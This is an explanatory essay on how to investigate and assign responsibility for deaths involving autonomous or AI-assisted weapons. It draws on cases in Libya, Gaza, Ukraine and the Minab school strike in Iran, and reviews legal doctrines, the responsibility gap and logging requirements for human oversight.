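Records disappear quickly, so the investigator should first copy the logs, take the robot and its control station out of use, and stop any automatic deletion. The investigator can then cover most of what matters by asking five questions.

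1. *Who chose the target?* Find whoever first proposed this person, vehicle or building, and everyone who could have rejected it. If a machine made the choice, find who set its search area and target types.
2. *What did those people know?* Recreate what they saw on the screen. Then compare it with what the organisation knew elsewhere, including evidence that an analyst or a program had discarded.
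3. *How long did they have?* Measure from the moment they began looking at the evidence to the last moment when a refusal would have counted.
4. *Could they have stopped the attack?* Test the stop command on the same software with the same radio delay. Ask, too, what happened to people who refused earlier requests.
5. *What record survives?* Note who has held it since the attack and what is missing.

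The investigator should label each answer as established, alleged or unknown. Independent evidence of different kinds can establish a fact, and so can an admission by the party that the fact embarrasses. An army's denial is also an allegation until evidence supports it.

If an operator approved a bad attack, the investigator can show the same screen to ten other trained operators, with the same time limit, and see how many approve the attack. Accident investigators call this a substitution test. If eight of the ten approve, replacing the operator won't prevent similar deaths.

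### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) described fighting near Tripoli in 2020, in which government forces drove back troops loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. It wrote that drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down convoys and retreating fighters. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives onto its target and explodes. According to the panel, the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" to an operator. Several news outlets took this to mean that a robot had hunted people on its own for the first time.

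The panel established much less than that. It listed the Kargu-2 among the weapons whose transfer to Libya broke the UN arms embargo, and named Turkey as responsible. But it did not say for certain that the drones killed anyone, as the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) points out. It also did not show that any particular attack took place without an operator. It used "remotely engaged" for both the drones and the autonomous weapons, which could suggest that somebody was steering them. Some readers took the panel's mention of "significant casualties" to mean Haftar's troops, but that sentence is about air-defence systems.

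STM, which makes the Kargu-2, later said the drone attacks only after an operator presses a button. That doesn't settle the matter either, because the Kargu-2 can fly under manual control or steer itself by machine vision, and the company had advertised the drone's ability to attack vehicles and people using machine learning.

Wreckage can identify a drone's model but is unlikely to show whether the drone was operating autonomously. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reproduces a news article in which the weapons researcher Zachary Kallenborn said that a Kargu-2 used autonomously "will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually". The battle also involved howitzers and rockets, so it would be hard to link a particular death to a particular weapon. Without the drone's memory or the control station's log, all five questions remain open. The only finding of responsibility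 was against Turkey for the transfer, and it didn't depend on answering any of them.

### Twenty seconds in Gaza

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. Lavender gave almost everyone in the territory a score from 1 to 100, and its list at one point included as many as 37,000 people (Fortune, 2024). One intelligence source called the human role a "rubber stamp" and said they normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the person was male (quoted in Longreads, 2024).

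The Israeli military has confirmed that its intelligence officers use AI, but says the output is advisory and people make the key decisions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). It did not deny that Lavender exists, but told CNN that it wasn't using AI to identify terrorists, as GZERO Media reported. The approval times and the error rate come from unnamed sources, and Fortune said it could not verify their claims. The 20-second figure is one person's description of their own practice, so it may not be the average.

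If the claims are accurate, the checking could not have worked. At 20 seconds each, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. The sources also said the system was about 90% accurate, so about 3,700 of the names would be wrong. Checking that the target is male would remove women from the list, but a male civil defence worker whom Lavender had mistaken for a fighter would pass.

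Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the two accounts partly agree, and that the important question is what happened after the machine's initial assessment. Twenty seconds might be enough to confirm a decision if another analyst had already spent an hour on it. The sources say no such analysis was required for Lavender's names, whereas the military says people made the decisions. The army's computers could probably settle this if they recorded when each officer opened a file, which documents they read and when they approved the strike. Until an independent body sees such records, the claim that reviews took 20 seconds remains a serious and specific allegation.

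### Self-guiding drones and armed ground robots in Ukraine

In Ukraine, many attack drones now have software for the last part of the flight, when jamming is often worst. The pilot flies by video and marks a target on the screen. The software then follows the target's shape and steers the drone into it, even if the radio link fails. The company Auterion said in July 2025 that it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits by the end of the year.

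A person has chosen the target in such an attack, so control looks good on the first question. But after the link drops, nobody can stop the drone. If it covers the last 500 metres at 25 metres per second, it flies for 20 seconds in which a soldier may surrender, or the software may switch from a truck to an ambulance passing in front of it. The pilot never sees the drone's video of those seconds, and the explosion usually destroys any copy on board, so the record is weakest for the part of the attack that the machine carried out alone.

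If a weapon's software looks for a new target after losing the old one, nobody has chosen what the weapon hits. Ukrainian military intelligence said in June 2025 that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself, but this is one side's account of an enemy weapon. As with the Kargu-2, examining a captured drone can reveal its capabilities but not whether it chose the target in a given attack.

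Armed ground robots in Ukraine have mostly had remote drivers. In July 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade said it had used only drones and ground robots to capture Russian soldiers. By the brigade's account, the soldiers held up a cardboard sign saying they wanted to surrender as a robot carrying explosives approached their dugout. If so, a person at a screen read the sign and didn't detonate the explosives. This is a good example of what human control can achieve, though the evidence comes from the brigade, which benefits from the story.

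A Ukrainian drone developer told Livingstone in March 2026 that an American strike on a school in Iran had exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare (*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*).

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a missile strike destroyed much of the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. Although no robot selected the school, the strike is relevant because it is the best-documented recent case in which software helped prepare a list of targets and people approved them.

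An Associated Press investigation found that at least one American missile hit the school, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that the building was the intended point of impact. The mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, while Iranian state media reported 168. The United States has not accepted responsibility. Its regional commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, testified only that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*.

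The mistake seems to have started with outdated coding from the Defense Intelligence Agency, which still marked the building as a military target when Central Command received it, as The New York Times (2026) reported from people briefed on the preliminary inquiry. A fence had separated the school from a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard base since some time between 2013 and 2016, and satellite pictures showed a sports field and painted walls. Bloomberg's sources said that Maven, the Pentagon's AI-supported targeting system, then recommended the site, among others, for the first day, and that some staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much (EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises the investigation). The Pentagon replies that Maven doesn't select targets independently and that commanders decide on every strike, which could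 be true even if Bloomberg's account is correct.

People disagree more about what the staff knew. According to a Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder describes, an analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019, but the analyst's note never reached the people planning the strike because the computer systems weren't connected. CNN's sources gave a more damaging account, saying that the targeting software had repeatedly warned staff to recheck old intelligence and that officials bypassed the warnings for "expediency" (The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026)). The first account points to a badly run organisation, but if officials did bypass warnings, that is evidence of what they knew.

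Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former officials who blame human analysts and think AI might have caught the error, since a simple internet search turned up the school. They seem right about where the false label came from, but that doesn't excuse the way the staff used Maven, which made it possible to approve old mistakes much faster.

There should have been enough time to check the target. Albergotti reports that reviewers normally look over such targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and a building doesn't move. Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Checking each one independently for ten minutes would take 167 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 21 people. Yet Bloomberg reported that specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site, and linked this to staff cuts.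 Commanders could also have called off the strike at any time before launch.

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites White House figures that American forces hit more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. At that pace, human approval of targets may become a formality.

The records appear to exist, but outsiders can't see them. The Pentagon opened an investigation into the Iran school strike in March and interviewed service members involved (The Jerusalem Post, *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). By 23 October the Pentagon had not announced a release date.

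It had already changed the system, however. Maven can now flag inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target, though it can't correct the military's main databases. If CNN's sources are right, extra warnings won't be enough, because staff bypassed the warnings they had. The software should not be able to put a target forward until a named person has checked recent pictures of it.

### Four routes to responsibility

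| Who answers | What a claimant or prosecutor has to show | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| The state | Its forces broke international law | Few courts can hear a case against a state that doesn't consent |
| The operator | A criminal state of mind at the time of the attack | An honest mistake is usually a defence |
| The commander | An unlawful order, or a failure to control subordinates | Proving what the commander knew |
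| The maker | A defective product, or knowing help with a crime | Military secrecy and legal protection for contractors |

The state is the simplest of these to hold responsible in principle. It answers for what its armed forces do, whether a soldier or a robot fired, and nobody has to prove that a particular person was guilty. In practice, it may refuse to accept responsibility. The UN mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the Minab strike was a war crime, but its report is not binding. The White House dismissed the Human Rights Council, which had commissioned the report, as a source of "unserious nonsense".

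Whether an individual is guilty can depend on the state of mind that a court requires. Ynet's *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) reports that the mission found American forces had acted recklessly. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as enough for the crime of wilfully attacking civilians. The statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC), which the United States hasn't joined, generally requires intent and knowledge, so a planner who took a reckless risk might be guilty under the tribunal's approach but not under the ICC's.

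Suing the maker works better for civilian robots than for military ones. EU rules that are due to apply to products sold from 9 December 2026 treat software as a product, which should help someone injured by a delivery robot. American courts often protect a military contractor from such suits if it built what the government specified and disclosed the dangers it knew about.

### Why a machine makes a poor subordinate

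Command responsibility is a superior's criminal liability for crimes that subordinates commit. A prosecutor has to prove three things about the superior:

- They had effective authority over the people who committed the crime.
- They knew about the crime, or had reason to know.
- They failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it or to punish those responsible.

Under Additional Protocol I, the second test is whether superiors had information that should have enabled them to conclude that a crime was happening. Under the ICC's statute, it is whether a military commander "should have known", which can also cover a commander who avoided finding out.

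The doctrine of command responsibility partly fits robots. A commander can ground a robot more easily than a battalion, and a test report showing that it shoots people who surrender is clear notice of danger. But nobody can punish a robot, and withdrawing it for repairs isn't punishment. More seriously, the doctrine depends on a subordinate having committed a crime. A robot has no criminal intent, so when it kills a civilian, it commits no crime for which the commander can share liability.

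A prosecutor would therefore have to treat the robot as a weapon and the commander as the person who used it, and prove the commander's own intent. That is harder than proving that the commander should have known. A careless commander may escape a charge that would have succeeded if soldiers had deliberately done the same thing.

The doctrine still covers the people around the machine. If operators knowingly approve unlawful attacks and their commander ignores it, the commander can be liable. If the operators were honestly mistaken, as the planners in Minab may have been, there may again be no underlying crime. Commanders are difficult to convict even when their troops are human. The ICC acquitted the Congolese commander Jean-Pierre Bemba on appeal in 2018, partly because the trial judges hadn't properly considered how little he could do from another country.

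States could close some of this gap by making it an offence to deploy a weapon negligently. Military law often already punishes neglect of duty, though usually with lighter sentences than those for war crimes.

### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that we hold people responsible for a machine because they can predict and control it. If a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory, its maker can't foresee what it will do and its operator can't correct it. Society must then either blame someone who had no real control or blame nobody.

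Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). The programmers can say that they warned the army about the weapon's limits, and that an autonomous weapon is supposed to make its own choices. The commander can say that the order to launch didn't determine whom the weapon attacked. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it can't suffer. Sparrow believed that a war can be fought justly only if someone is responsible for the deaths in it, and concluded that using such weapons is unethical.

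The usual reply is that responsibility rests with whoever decides to deploy the weapon. The military lawyer Michael Schmitt, for example, has argued that a person can be accountable for an attack without controlling each engagement. Someone who lets an aggressive dog loose in a playground can't excuse themselves by saying they didn't know which child it would bite. This argument again traces responsibility back to an earlier choice. Sparrow had considered this reply, and thought that holding the commander responsible became less fair as the machine made more of its own choices.

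The reply seems right when the commander knew the weapon was unpredictable, because it was wrong to use it anyway. It also gives armies another reason to freeze a robot's software during operations. It doesn't help in Crootof's case of a well-tested weapon that does something unforeseen, where nobody is guilty but the victims still need an answer. Crootof has proposed "war torts", under which states would pay for serious violations without anyone proving an individual's guilt. That would compensate families, but it wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks, as Sparrow does, that a person must be responsible for each death.

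Madeleine Clare Elish described a different danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the nearest operator in an automated system can take the blame in a similar way, protecting the technology and the company behind it.

In 2018, an Uber test car driving itself hit and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona while the safety driver was streaming a television show on a phone. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving, and its software didn't account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver was at fault, but the company had designed a job that required a person to watch a machine for hours and react within seconds, which people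 are known to be bad at.

An armed force could easily do the same. If it gives an officer 20 seconds per target, the officer's name will be on every approval, while the person who set that limit may not appear in the file. An investigator should therefore ask who decided the number of robots, the time limit and the screen design, and treat those decisions as part of the attack.

### What the logs have to show

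The September UN text leaves most details of accountability to each army, so a deployer has to specify the logs in its own rules and contracts. The investigator needs particular log entries to answer each question.

| Question | What to record |
|---|---|
| Who chose the target? | The name and role of everyone who proposed, approved or rejected it; the software version; the permitted area and target types |
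| What did they know? | The exact screen they saw; the original sensor data; other identifications the software considered; any warning, and who dismissed it |
| How long did they have? | When the request arrived, when the person opened it and when they answered; how many other requests were waiting |
| Could they have stopped it? | Every stop command, when the robot received it and how it responded; the state of the radio link |
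| What record survives? | Every copy, change and deletion; any period without data |

All the machines need synchronised clocks. If the robot's clock and the operator's differ by 15 seconds, nobody can tell whether an approval took 20 seconds or 5. The robot may be destroyed in the attack, so it should send the most important log entries to its control station while it still has a link.

The unit should also keep records of refused requests and uneventful missions. If an officer approved all 400 requests, spending six seconds on each, the approval probably wasn't a real check. But the machine may also have been right every time, so supervisors should occasionally insert a plainly wrong test request, with the weapon disconnected, and log whether the officer refuses it.

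Operators may feel watched when all this is recorded, and an enemy who stole the files would learn how the unit works. An inspector outside the chain of command should hold a sealed copy and open it only after a death or a complaint, or as part of a random check. The commander whose decisions are in the log shouldn't be able to delete it.

### A death at the depot

Suppose an army at war guards an ammunition depot with six armed robots. Each robot can propose a target, but a sergeant has to approve the shot, and a request that gets no answer within 30 seconds counts as refused. One night a robot kills a civilian truck driver who was walking towards the fence, carrying a wheel wrench, to ask for help. The unit correctly reports that a human operator approved the shot.

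| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:14:05 | Robot 4 detects a person 140 metres away |
| 02:14:09 | Its request arrives while the sergeant is examining one from robot 2 |
| 02:14:31 | The sergeant opens the request and sees a still picture labelled "armed" |
| 02:14:35 | The sergeant approves |
| 02:14:36 | The robot fires |

*Who chose the target?* The robot picked out the driver and the sergeant approved. But nine days earlier, a software update had lowered the confidence the robot needed to label someone "armed" from 90% to 60%. The manufacturer described this as "improved detection", and the officer who accepted the update didn't ask for a new legal review.

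*What did they know?* The software had estimated a 62% chance that the object was a rifle and a 35% chance that it was a tool, but the screen showed only the label. The sergeant didn't know about the update. The depot's commander had received two written reports that week of robots mistaking tools for weapons.

*How long did they have?* The sergeant looked at the picture for four seconds, with eight left before the request expired. There was no need to hurry, because at walking pace the driver would have taken about a minute and a half to reach the robot. A reviewer whose log showed only the request and the approval might think the sergeant had spent 26 seconds deciding.

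*Could they have stopped it?* The sergeant could have refused or simply let the request expire. After the approval, one second wasn't enough.

The surviving log is complete except for the operator's screen, which the investigator rebuilds from the stored picture and the software version. Eight out of ten other operators approve the same request under the same conditions.

The state should compensate the driver's family, whoever else was at fault. The sergeant made a real mistake, since waiting was safe, but by the substitution test most colleagues would probably have made it too, so retraining is fairer than prosecution. Command responsibility doesn't apply to the depot's commander, because the sergeant's honest mistake probably wasn't a war crime and a robot can't commit one. But there is a strong case for charging the commander with neglecting a duty under military law, because the commander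 had two warnings, left the robots armed and had recently raised the number of robots per operator from three to six. The officer who accepted the update should face the same inquiry.

The army may also have a claim against the manufacturer for describing a lower threshold as an improvement. The robots should guard the depot with their guns locked until someone restores the old threshold and changes the screen to show the chance that an object is a tool.
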